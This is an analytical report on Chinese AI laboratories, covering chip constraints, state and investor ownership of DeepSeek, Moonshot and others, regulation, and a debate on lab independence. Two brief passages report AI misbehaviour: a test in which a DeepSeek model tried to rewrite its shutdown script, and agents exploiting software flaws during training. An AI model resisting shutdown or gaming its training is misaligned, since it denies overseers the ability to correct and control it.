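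Developers can switch to a new chip more easily for running a finished model than for training one, because a finished model's parameters no longer change. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, told Science and Technology Daily that running models on Chinese chips could free the best chips for developing new models. Training on Chinese chips is also possible. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI processors, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, which would require Huawei to make far more good chips than it does now.

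### Whether chips explain the gap

Liang now attributes almost all of the difference between Chinese and American laboratories to computing power. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. The compute used to train leading models has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the compute would be about 15 months behind if only compute mattered, but the measured lag is about six months. National compute is only a rough stand-in for what laboratories use, but the gap between the two figures is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers get more from each chip, learn a lot from American models, or both.

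Scarcity has encouraged some of this efficiency, and DeepSeek's smaller caches are the clearest case. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers towards "other axes of progress". But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too. If a new method halves the computing power needed for training, an American company with seven times as many chips still has seven times the effective computing power.

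Chips also explain little about the differences among Chinese laboratories. ByteDance has more computing power than Moonshot but trails it in language models. DePue found only traces of Hopper chips in the newest Alibaba and Zhipu models he could read, yet both compete with laboratories that have used Blackwell chips. Liang's remarks about the shortage of expert labelling suggest that data matters too.

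A shortage of computing power is probably the largest single cause of the national gap, because it limits experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Management and data better explain why one Chinese laboratory does better than another. Liang also thinks China spreads its resources over too many developers of general models, and expects only three or four to remain in serious competition. If he is right, mergers and closures could give each survivor more chips without new imports.

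### Who feels the shortage most

Large companies have the most ways around the shortage. They can get American licences, place big orders with Huawei and, until November, rent whole data centres abroad. ByteDance may therefore lose more computing power than anyone else under the new rule. Large companies' researchers also compete with paying customers for chips, as Qwen's team did at Alibaba.

Start-ups need fewer chips, and a few thousand can be enough to train a leading model. But they have less spare computing power when a model becomes popular. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after releasing K3, and Zhipu raised its prices. Companies that rent most of their computing power, as Zhipu does, are more exposed to a change in the rules than DeepSeek, which prefers to own its chips.

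State laboratories have turned to Chinese hardware and to models developed by others. Peng Cheng Laboratory has used Ascend chips since 2020, and Shanghai AI Laboratory builds on Alibaba's Qwen models.

Universities are the worst placed to get computing power. A single Blackwell chip costs $70,000, as much as an ordinary four-year grant from the National Natural Science Foundation. Professors can still study small models or adapt open ones, but they usually need a company's chips to test whether an idea works at the frontier.

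## Investors, the state and control over the laboratories

Start-up laboratories pay for chips mainly with investors' money, and some of those investors are government bodies. An investor's economic interest is its share of the company's value. Its share of the votes, which can be far larger or smaller, determines whether it can choose directors or block a decision. The table compares five start-ups, mainly using corporate records that WireScreen traced in August 2026.

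| Company | Founders' economic interest | Founders' votes | State stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 67% | Nearly all | Nearly 5%, mostly without votes |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | Not public | 18.1% of the Beijing company |
| Zhipu | Group of eight shareholders, about 27% | About 27% | 4.9% at listing, plus Tsinghua's 3.5% |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% | 72.1% at listing | No figure |
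| StepFun | No current figure | Not public | Shanghai and Hong Kong government investors, size unknown |

The figure for the state's stake in DeepSeek is an estimate. State investors put about 28.5 billion yuan into the second funding round and received about 4.6% of the company (28.5 / 615.5). The national AI fund holds another 0.23%, and those are the only state-held shares with votes.

Some of the shares held by MiniMax's founder carry extra votes, which gives him more voting power than his stake alone would. Hong Kong allows up to ten votes per share. A founder who held a fifth of a company's shares, with ten votes each, would have about 71% of the votes if every other share carried one.

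The figures for Moonshot need more caution. Most of these start-ups began with a holding company abroad, in which venture capitalists owned shares, and a Chinese company that did the work. Chinese records cover only the Chinese company, so Yang's 51.8% may differ from his share of the whole group. WireScreen's only register for StepFun dates from before April 2026, when StepFun dismantled this structure.

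### Tracing Moonshot's shareholders

Moonshot's Beijing company had thirteen direct shareholders in August 2026, and none was a government body. They were Yang, a Tencent investment vehicle, and other funds, partnerships and individuals. WireScreen calculated look-through ownership, which is the share each ultimate owner holds through all chains of shareholders. The calculation multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds the results for chains that lead to the same owner.

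One investment partnership held 11.8% of the Beijing company, for example. If a city government owned 40% of a firm that had supplied a tenth of the partnership's money, its look-through stake in Moonshot would be

0.4 × 0.1 × 11.8% ≈ 0.47%

WireScreen found eighteen government bodies this way, which together held 18.1%. The national pension fund held 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, the central government's agency for state companies 1.3% and the city of Yangzhou 1%. Thirteen held 0.6% or less each. The total depends on how the state is defined, since WireScreen recorded state enterprises and guidance funds separately and left out state-linked insurers that held a further 1.8%.

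These holdings do not by themselves show that the state controls Moonshot. An investor in a partnership usually can't tell the manager how to vote, and a pension fund and a district office may want different things. Even if all eighteen could vote together, 18.1% would not be enough to block a merger or a change to the company's articles. Chinese company law generally requires a two-thirds majority for these decisions, so blocking one takes more than a third of the votes.

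Even a small stake can carry a contractual right to a veto or a board seat, which the share register would not show. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) argues that the state usually holds minority stakes in AI companies and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders run the business. Its cases are older companies such as Baidu and Tencent, so the argument may not apply to Moonshot.

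Look-through figures can also misidentify the owner. WireScreen's records attribute 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma, a founder of Tencent. This stake may be Tencent's investment, since Chinese internet companies often register their mainland subsidiaries in their founders' names.

### How state venture funds work

Government guidance funds invest public and private money in industries the state favours. By the end of 2024 they had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. In January 2025 the government added a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI, probably the one that bought the voting stake in DeepSeek.

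National funds rarely choose companies themselves. A larger fund announced later in 2025 puts money into three regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private venture capitalists usually run. This brings in people who know the industry, but each of them adds conditions. Local officials often require a company to invest in their area, and they want results before their next posting, usually within three to five years. As a result, companies often face demands for returns within that period, even though the money is nominally invested for 15 to 20 years.

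The contracts add to the pressure. In more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals, investors can make the company buy back their shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for listing. The founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time. Zhipu's early investors had such a right until the company listed. State money is therefore often not patient funding, though DeepSeek's investors have accepted much easier terms.

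Start-ups can't easily avoid state money, because foreign investors have largely withdrawn. They took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. In 2024, state sources provided 82% of the new outside money put into venture funds. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports that Chinese equity investment fell in 2024 for the fourth year in a row, although investment in information technology rose by 30.5%.

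Local backing also brings political risk. StepFun raised money from Shanghai state funds in January 2026, and Hong Kong's government investment company joined its next round. On 24 November, the authorities announced an investigation of Shanghai's Party chief, Chen Jining, a former president of Tsinghua (Lin, 2026, *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation*). StepFun then suspended its planned Hong Kong listing while investigators examined technology investments that Chen had supported, according to a Reuters report of 4 December summarised on the Taiwanese site Cnyes.

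### Why Tencent and Alibaba finance their competitors

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, though both develop their own models. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with a 12.6% stake as of August 2026.

Alibaba and Tencent probably have several reasons to invest in AI start-ups. Both sell cloud computing, and a start-up that trains large models is a big customer. Qwen's researchers have complained that start-ups get access to machines more easily than they do, which suggests that Alibaba takes such customers seriously. Tencent also uses other companies' models, including DeepSeek's in its chatbot. If a start-up overtakes an investor's own laboratory, the investor's shares in the start-up make up for some of the loss.

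This helps the start-ups survive, but it may give their competitors power over them. A cloud supplier that is also a shareholder could favour its own laboratory when chips are short. DeepSeek has limited this risk by owning chips and giving Tencent no vote.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A company listed in Hong Kong has to publish accounts twice a year, report changes in its shares every month and promptly disclose news that could affect its share price. Extra rules apply to dealings with large shareholders. If MiniMax bought a large amount of computing from Alibaba, for instance, it would have to disclose the terms and might need the other shareholders' approval. MiniMax's founder also loses his extra votes on a few questions, such as appointing independent directors.

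This shows rivals and customers how much a laboratory spends, but none of it obliges the laboratory to reveal its research or make a profit by a certain date.

Shanghai requires quarterly reports as well. In June 2026 its exchange clarified how AI companies could list before they had "a certain scale of revenue" (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). This suits a research laboratory, but regulators can still delay listings. *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that the mainland exchanges accepted 242 applications in the first half of the year and only six from July to early November.

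Regulators also influence where a laboratory is legally based. *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026) described signs that Beijing was tightening the rules for Chinese companies incorporated abroad. StepFun gave up its offshore structure in April 2026 so that its Chinese company could list directly, according to iFeng Tech's *StepFun may file for a Hong Kong listing today* (2026). In August, only two of the five start-ups, MiniMax and Moonshot, still had a holding company abroad, and Moonshot was replacing its own.

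### How the party-state can direct a laboratory without owning it

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other government bodies. Their models must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of approved services appeared, including those from Zhipu and MiniMax.

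Under technical guidance from 2024, developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Models must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. These rules affect how developers train chatbots, but they exempt research models that the public can't use and leave laboratories free to choose most of their research topics.

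The Communist Party also has organisations inside private companies. Party rules call for one wherever at least three members work, and company law requires the employer to support it. In April 2018 regulators closed a ByteDance joke app, and Zhang Yiming apologised and promised to strengthen Party work in the company. Three years later a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. These cases show that officials can influence a private company with little or no ownership, but both mainly concerned content, so they are little evidence of influence over research at Seed or the start-ups.

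Data rules give the internet regulator another way to intervene. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending sensitive user data to its Claude models, and the regulator began investigating the two companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026) noted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic had described a larger campaign by that company. The investigation could delay Moonshot's listing and so affect its funding, even if the regulator imposes no penalty.

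Officials have also restricted researchers' travel. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies needed approval to go abroad, according to Newtalk's *China's exit controls on AI and semiconductor talent* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had told some executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that, under published rules in force since 15 September, the government can stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn only from actual cases how broadly officials interpret the rules.

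The best-documented intervention is the blocked sale of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Its parent had offices in Beijing and Wuhan but laid off Chinese staff and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, later ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In August 2026 Manus told users it was becoming independent again. By October it had raised over $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office, as Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

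Manus does not develop frontier models, but its case matters for any Chinese laboratory that hopes to follow DeepMind, which obtained money and chips by selling itself to a foreign company. The Chinese government can block such a sale even after the seller has moved abroad. It has also told several technology companies to refuse American investment unless officials approve it, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report summarised by Cnyes. A Chinese laboratory that runs short of money therefore depends more on domestic backers than DeepMind did.

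Export controls could limit what a laboratory publishes or sells abroad. In August 2020, when the United States was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, so ByteDance needed a licence to sell TikTok's algorithm. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers running restricted models on machines abroad but not foreign customers' access through a website or API. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The effect on DeepSeek and Moonshot would depend largely on whether officials treated a new model's weights as an open-source export.

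In all these cases officials prevented or delayed something but did not choose a research topic. Cheng and Lim found that local governments mostly use grants and other financial support to encourage particular work. A laboratory can therefore have considerable freedom in its daily research and still need permission to sell itself, relocate or send its staff abroad.

### American restriction lists

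The United States has several lists with different effects. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits access to American technology, includes Zhipu and BAAI. In February 2025, Zhipu was the only one of the five start-ups on any of the American lists WireScreen checked.

The Defense Department has a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies. It added Tencent and CATL, two of DeepSeek's main investors, in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. The list restricts the department's purchases and can discourage others from doing business with the listed companies, but it doesn't stop them from buying chips.

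Treasury rules in force since January 2025 also forbid some American investments in Chinese AI and require investors to report others. The United States issued its first fine under these rules in October 2026, over a robotics deal, according to Peng. American investors therefore face restrictions from both governments.

### Whether the state is aiming for AGI

China's national plans mention general AI, but people disagree about its importance. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that it has become a top priority. The 2017 national AI plan listed theory for general AI among its research subjects. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, called for attention to AGI. Beijing's city government promised the same year to explore new paths to AGI, and Shanghai began a programme in 2025 that covered fields including brain-inspired and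 embodied intelligence.

The national AI+ plan of August 2025 is weaker evidence of state support for AGI than Johnson suggests. It aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with existing kinds of models. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to pursue basic research but also to emphasise applications. Johnson interprets this speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

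The Chinese term for AGI is loose, which makes the question harder. Johnson cites a "general AI" competition in Anhui province with more than 300 teams, but it was a contest for applications. He also cites Eddie Wu's speech about superintelligence as a sign of what the party-state thinks, although Wu was speaking for Alibaba.

State investors' purchase of nearly 5% of DeepSeek is better evidence of state interest in AGI, because Liang openly tells investors that he is pursuing it. But these investors may have bought the shares for profit or to support Chinese chips. Chinese policy accepts AGI as a research aim, but its measurable national targets are mostly about AI adoption.

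### Safety commitments and who could stop a project

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to define thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were supposed to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu did not. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Zhipu were among 17 companies that signed Chinese industry commitments, which included testing models for dangerous behaviour and researching frontier safety.

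DeepSeek has published some safety results, including tests of R1's resistance to harmful requests in its *Nature* paper on the model. It rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the V4.1 report, it described agents that exploited software flaws during training. These disclosures are useful, but DeepSeek does not state in them what level of danger would make it stop.

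In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades for safety. Its grades depend partly on what companies publish, and Chinese companies may leave more of this to regulators.

Inside DeepSeek, only Liang could stop a dangerous project against the wishes of its managers. Yan has similar power at MiniMax. Zhipu's other shareholders could in theory outvote its founders, but they would have to know about the project first. The ownership records show no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation, which can replace OpenAI's directors without owning most of the company's shares.

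The government could certainly stop a project it knew about, but its rules for public chatbots apply too late for some dangers. They exempt models in internal use, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The interventions described here concerned content, user data, and people or technology leaving the country. They are weak evidence that officials would recognise a dangerous capability in time, or would halt a project they considered important for competing with the United States.

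## The dispute over whether independent laboratories can last in China

People who follow Chinese AI agree on most of the facts about DeepSeek but disagree about what those facts prove. Some think DeepSeek has already shown that China can have a laboratory like the early DeepMind. A second group thinks Chinese institutions reward improvement over invention, and a third thinks DeepSeek's success will end its independence. A fourth thinks China does better with many competing laboratories and doesn't need an OpenAI.

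The dispute covers four questions: whether anyone without a fortune could build another DeepSeek, whether making AI cheaper counts as original research, whether politics has changed what any laboratory studies, and whether Western laboratories are still independent enough to serve as the standard.

### What the laboratory leaders think

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Lin Junyang, who still led Qwen's technical work. DeepSeek did not attend. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

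Lin called this a dangerous question. When pressed for a number, he said "I think it's 20%" and added that even this was very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs' translation, *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), also gives 20%. Liu's analysis for CNN, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent". The two longer translations agree, so 20% is the safer figure.

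He said that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and that OpenAI and others put much of theirs into next-generation research. At Qwen, serving existing customers used up most of the chips. His ratio looks too high for the two countries as a whole, and about seven to one is a better estimate, but he knew from experience how little computing power Qwen had left for research.

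Yao thought the chance was "quite high", because Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. He named three obstacles: the machines that print circuits on chips, the reluctance of Chinese businesses to pay for software, and a shortage of people willing to bet on unproven ideas. Tang said "we're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good" and warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening, because most of the best American models are closed.

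The forecasts have little bearing on independence, because a department of Alibaba could become the world leader, and a laboratory can be independent without leading, as DeepMind was in its first years. The speakers' remarks about how Chinese researchers choose problems are more useful.

### DeepSeek as proof

DeepSeek shows that China can produce an independent laboratory. In an interview that ChinaTalk published in early 2025, its host, Jordan Schneider, listed three ways DeepSeek resembled the early OpenAI. Both had a young chief executive with a distant goal and no clear plan for making money. Both were small, with about 150 people at OpenAI in 2020 and a similar number of engineers at DeepSeek. Both preferred gifted people in their twenties to experienced ones. His guest, the investor Kevin Xu, called DeepSeek a "university-like AI research lab".

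DeepSeek has also stayed independent for about as long as DeepMind and OpenAI did. DeepMind sold itself to Google less than four years after its founding, and OpenAI took its first investment from Microsoft after about three and a half years. DeepSeek was three and a half years old in November 2026, and Liang Wenfeng still controlled it. On this comparison, China has already produced an independent laboratory, but it is unclear whether it can keep one independent for longer than Britain and the United States did.

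Xu himself thought DeepSeek too unusual to prove much about China, and advised people to "pause before extrapolating a larger pattern". Liang's hedge fund paid for everything, so DeepSeek did not have to hire famous researchers to impress investors or promise them a product. If that funding was essential, another lab like DeepSeek would need a founder able and willing to provide it. Lin said at AGI-Next that wealthy people in China prefer safe investments, which would make such founders rare.

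Lin's own laboratory is the best test of this objection. He founded it after leaving Alibaba, and investors valued it at $2 billion before it had a product, revenue or an announced name, according to PEdaily's *This year's hottest founder born in the 1990s* (2026). The venture capital firms HSG and Gaorong reportedly invested $100 million each and Tencent $20 million. In August he introduced the company as Pragmatik Labs, based in Shanghai. A Shanghai state fund had also invested, as Dina (2026) reported in *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*.

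Those three investors put in $220 million, more than High-Flyer spent on its 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, and got only about 11% of the company at the reported valuation. A Chinese researcher therefore no longer needs a personal fortune to start a laboratory, though Lin had a worldwide reputation from Qwen, which is almost as rare.

It is less clear that Lin can keep going as Liang did. News of the funding came out five days before Zhipu's shares peaked. The shares have since lost almost nine-tenths of their value, so the next researcher may find investors less generous. At $70,000 a chip, $220 million would buy only about 3,100 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, leaving nothing for salaries. That is roughly the size of the largest cluster Moonshot is thought to have used for Kimi K3. Lin will have to return to investors long before DeepSeek did. Moonshot has survived by doing so, but under more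 commercial pressure than DeepSeek. Although others can now repeat DeepSeek's founding, none has gone three years without outside investors as it did.

### From 1 to 10

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science arose in Europe even though China had for centuries been better at applying knowledge of nature to practical needs. Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, applied this question to AI in a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. He thinks China is weak at making original breakthroughs, which he calls going from 0 to 1, but very good at improving and selling them, which he calls going from 1 to 10.

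Huang's explanation comes from Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Tsinghua. Wu argues that Chinese culture lacks the spirit of "knowledge for its own sake" and has an overwhelmingly strong tradition of learning for practical use. Huang thinks seeking useful knowledge is as worthy as seeking truth, so he does not consider this a defect. But he believes original knowledge usually comes from people who pursue it for a long time without a use in mind. Huang's team also spent two years visiting research institutes and companies in southern and eastern China, and found that people there were much less confident about their technical level than the public was.

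An old and widely shared culture does not easily explain differences between laboratories in the same country. Microsoft's researchers in Beijing took a step from 0 to 1 around 2015, and most of DeepSeek's researchers also trained in China. Huang himself credits DeepSeek's V2 model with an innovation in design.

Other answers to Needham's question fit these cases better. The economist Justin Yifu Lin blames the imperial civil service examinations, which rewarded able people for memorising the classics far more than for learning mathematics or doing experiments. Huang Yasheng of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed a similar view. If rewards are the problem, a laboratory that rewards different things should get different results, as Microsoft's and DeepSeek's did.

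At AGI-Next, Yao said that in China "people still prefer to work on safer problems". In his account, once someone has shown that pretraining works, Chinese teams are confident they can master it within months, however hard it is. Far fewer will take on long-term memory or continual learning (getting a model to keep learning after its training ends), because they don't know whether their approach will work. He also thought Chinese laboratories other than DeepSeek cared too much about leaderboards.

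But Yao thought much of the difference might disappear with time, since OpenAI had started earlier. He also said that American laboratories may differ more from one another than Chinese laboratories do from American ones. Tang's career is a counterexample to the preference for safety. He told the meeting that in 2019, a year before GPT-3, his group was doing well internationally in two other fields and dropped both to work on large models.

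The Stanford economists Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that an industrial revolution needs a long series of breakthroughs that build on one another. They think this requires independent courts, private investors who take risks, and open debate. They accept that a one-party state can still mobilise resources and produce "shining stars like DeepSeek", as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik.

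DeepSeek is a poor example of state mobilisation, because a private hedge fund paid for its early work. Guo and Xu also write that major international AI awards have rarely, if ever, gone to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. That is probably true of the highest honours, but in 2025 papers led by researchers at DeepSeek and Qwen won best-paper prizes at ACL and NeurIPS, two of the field's main conferences.

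Their demand for a series of breakthroughs is harder to meet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance have built on one another's methods since 2024, but mostly to make training and running models cheaper or more reliable. Whether these improvements count as breakthroughs depends on the definition of originality. Huang defines an original innovation as creating something from nothing, a standard that even OpenAI's first GPT model would not meet. Yao asks whether China can lead a new "paradigm", such as pretraining or reasoning, and no Chinese laboratory has done so. DeepSeek's methods count as original only under a looser definition, based on whether rivals adopt them.

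Lin argued that efficiency work could lead to something bigger, because poorer laboratories have to design their algorithms and hardware together, while those with plenty of chips have little incentive to. He regretted that Alibaba had missed a chance to do this. In 2021 its chip designers asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, the time it takes to develop a new chip. He would not commit himself, and three years later models were still transformers. Such joint design remains a hope, and Lin thought the chance that it would lead to a breakthrough was real but not large.

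Continual learning would be a fair test because Yao named it as the kind of problem Chinese researchers avoid. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to solve it before anything else. In the unconfirmed transcript translated by The Low Down, he says that few people are working on it, that DeepSeek has many promising ideas but none has worked yet, and that nobody elsewhere has found a method either. DeepSeek is therefore willing to attempt an unproven problem, but it has not yet solved it.

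### What success attracts

In early 2025, Schneider and Kevin Xu were already worried that DeepSeek's success could lead to government interference. Liang had just met Premier Li Qiang, and Xu thought Liang was probably the only developer of general AI in the room. Xu said the state might "do a little too much" and disrupt an arrangement that worked well. Schneider considered Party meetings a minor nuisance. He expected the government to restrict the release of models once they became powerful enough to be dangerous, which would hurt a company that takes pride in publishing everything. Xu thought DeepSeek's structure had a good chance of lasting another year or two.

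Much of this has happened. DeepSeek took its first outside investment about 16 months later. State investors supplied over a quarter of the money in the second round, and officials now reportedly control its leading researchers' travel. The national AI fund also bought more shares in that round, so its voting stake rose to 0.39% instead of shrinking, according to company records that China.com reported.

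On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek also changed how it decides to release models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy that requires one approval for offering a model online and another for publishing its weights. DeepSeek will decide whether to publish the weights by comparing the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it could now withhold the weights of its most capable models.

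This resembles what Schneider predicted, except that ChinaTechNews does not report any government order. A more immediate reason for caution was a test Concordia AI had published about a week earlier, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them. The commerce ministry's October proposal to control AI exports may also have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. In either case, the policy affects which models DeepSeek publishes but not its research topics.

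The clearest sign of political influence on DeepSeek's research is its engineers' work on running models on Huawei's chips, though American export controls would give the company good reason to do this even if the Chinese government had no opinion. ChinaTalk noticed that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, used phrases such as "historic mission" when discussing China's dependence on foreign chips, and thought he had partly settled into the role of national champion.

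There is no public evidence that officials have made any of these companies take up or drop a research topic. This is only moderately reassuring, because a researcher who avoids a sensitive subject leaves no record of it, and the government has had little reason to object to better attention methods or cheaper training. It might object if a laboratory developed something with obvious military value and wanted to publish it.

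The dispute is also about investors. Jenny Xiao of the venture capital firm Leonis Capital told Liu that many Chinese AI companies want to list quickly because they are "burning a lot of cash". DeepSeek is now preparing to list as well. Those who expect success to end DeepSeek's independence were right that investors would arrive, but so far Liang has kept control. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, concluded that the first funding round had strengthened his position, and the second gave most investors no vote.

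### Many laboratories instead of one

Huang's view of Chinese culture leads him to argue against heavy spending on basic research. The United States wants to win the contest in AI, he writes, but for China "not losing" would be enough. He adds that applied projects often take money labelled as basic research and produce only papers. He thinks the state should be a large customer for AI and let companies compete to supply it. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology made a similar case at AGI-Next. The internet began in the United States, he said, but Chinese companies built world-leading services such as WeChat. He expects them to do the same in consumer AI, where many different ideas can flourish.

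Chinese laboratories share methods, which supports this view. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's design, and DeepSeek then used Moonshot's work on Muon and ByteDance's Hyper-Connections. In effect, they run parts of a common research programme under separate owners. A country with one dominant laboratory would suffer badly if that laboratory's managers made a mistake. When Alibaba began to break up Lin's group, the rest of the field carried on, and Lin started another laboratory within months.

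Liang disagrees. He thinks China has too many developers of general models, and he complained to investors that "every player does the same thing", while in the United States resources are concentrated in about three companies. He would benefit if his competitors closed, but Lin's complaint supports his view, because each company has to serve its own customers before it can spare chips for research. The waste is greatest in pretraining, where several companies pay for similar runs. Duplication matters less for early ideas, which benefit when many people think about the same problem.

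Huang's plan also assumes that other countries can't keep basic research secret. Guo and Xu expect the opposite, because laboratories are less likely to share breakthroughs as relations between China and the United States worsen. The history of reasoning models gives each side some support. OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but knowing that such a model was possible was enough for DeepSeek and Moonshot to develop their own methods, which they published four months later. The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 may be harder to match, since no Chinese laboratory had done so by early December.

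Competition also can't replace laboratories that take risks. Muon, latent attention and Hyper-Connections spread quickly, but somebody first had to pay for work that no customer had asked for. China needs several organisations with the freedom to do such work, though it may not need one as dominant as OpenAI was in 2022. That need brings the fourth position closer to the first than Huang suggests.

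### Hassabis and Bell Labs

ChinaTalk asked whether Liang is "the Demis of China". Like Demis Hassabis, he regards AGI as the only problem worth his time and resents distractions from it. But Liang thinks making money and pursuing AGI can support each other, while Hassabis disliked raising money and sold DeepMind partly so he could stop. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis later complained that from Google's headquarters he looked like just another employee.

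The comparison fails mainly because Liang has never needed a parent company like Google. At DeepSeek he holds both the role Hassabis had at DeepMind and the one Larry Page had at Google. This protects him from the disappointment Hassabis suffered, but it leaves nobody to correct him.

Liang has fewer ways out than Hassabis had, as the blocked sale of Manus showed. ChinaTalk points out that Hassabis had to deal with the politics of a large company, while Liang's company has become a symbol of the rivalry between two countries. Liang seems to understand the danger. He describes DeepSeek as ordinary people who work well together, and discourages praise of individual heroes.

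The two men also differ on safety. DeepMind's founders considered the risks of AGI a reason to build it themselves. According to ChinaTalk, those risks never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting. DeepSeek's December policy does address some of them, so the company's position may be changing.

An investor at the same meeting suggested Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, as another model. Researchers there invented the transistor and information theory. Liang answered that DeepSeek had "no model to imitate". "Bell Labs explicitly didn't need to commercialise, whereas we explicitly do", he said in The Low Down's translation. He added that many great companies had wanted more than profit, and that this had helped their business.

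His answer is only partly right about Bell Labs. Its researchers worked for a company that wanted a better telephone network, and AT&T used many of their inventions. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of the laboratory's most productive years, so telephone customers paid for the research and no competitor could undercut it. DeepSeek has no such protection, because anyone may run its models and sell access to them, and customers can quickly switch to a rival.

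Bell Labs also had a broader scope than DeepSeek. It employed thousands of people in physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering, and some of its best discoveries came from fields that seemed remote from telephones. Liang turns down work that he thinks won't lead to AGI. That makes good use of scarce chips, but DeepSeek will miss discoveries in the areas he rules out.

DeepSeek is most like AT&T's Bell Labs in how its results spread. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, mostly without charge, and other companies built an industry on the transistor. DeepSeek publishes its methods by choice, and its competitors have used them in much the same way.

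### Whether Western laboratories are still the standard

The argument that success ends independence fits DeepMind and OpenAI quite well, since both gave up their independence without any Communist Party involvement. Its point about investors therefore applies to any laboratory that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. DeepSeek's situation is different because the Chinese state can block a sale or stop researchers from leaving the country.

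DeepSeek is already more independent than today's Google DeepMind, because Liang answers to no parent company. The comparison with OpenAI is closer, because OpenAI depends much more on outside investors but has a foundation that provides a check DeepSeek lacks.

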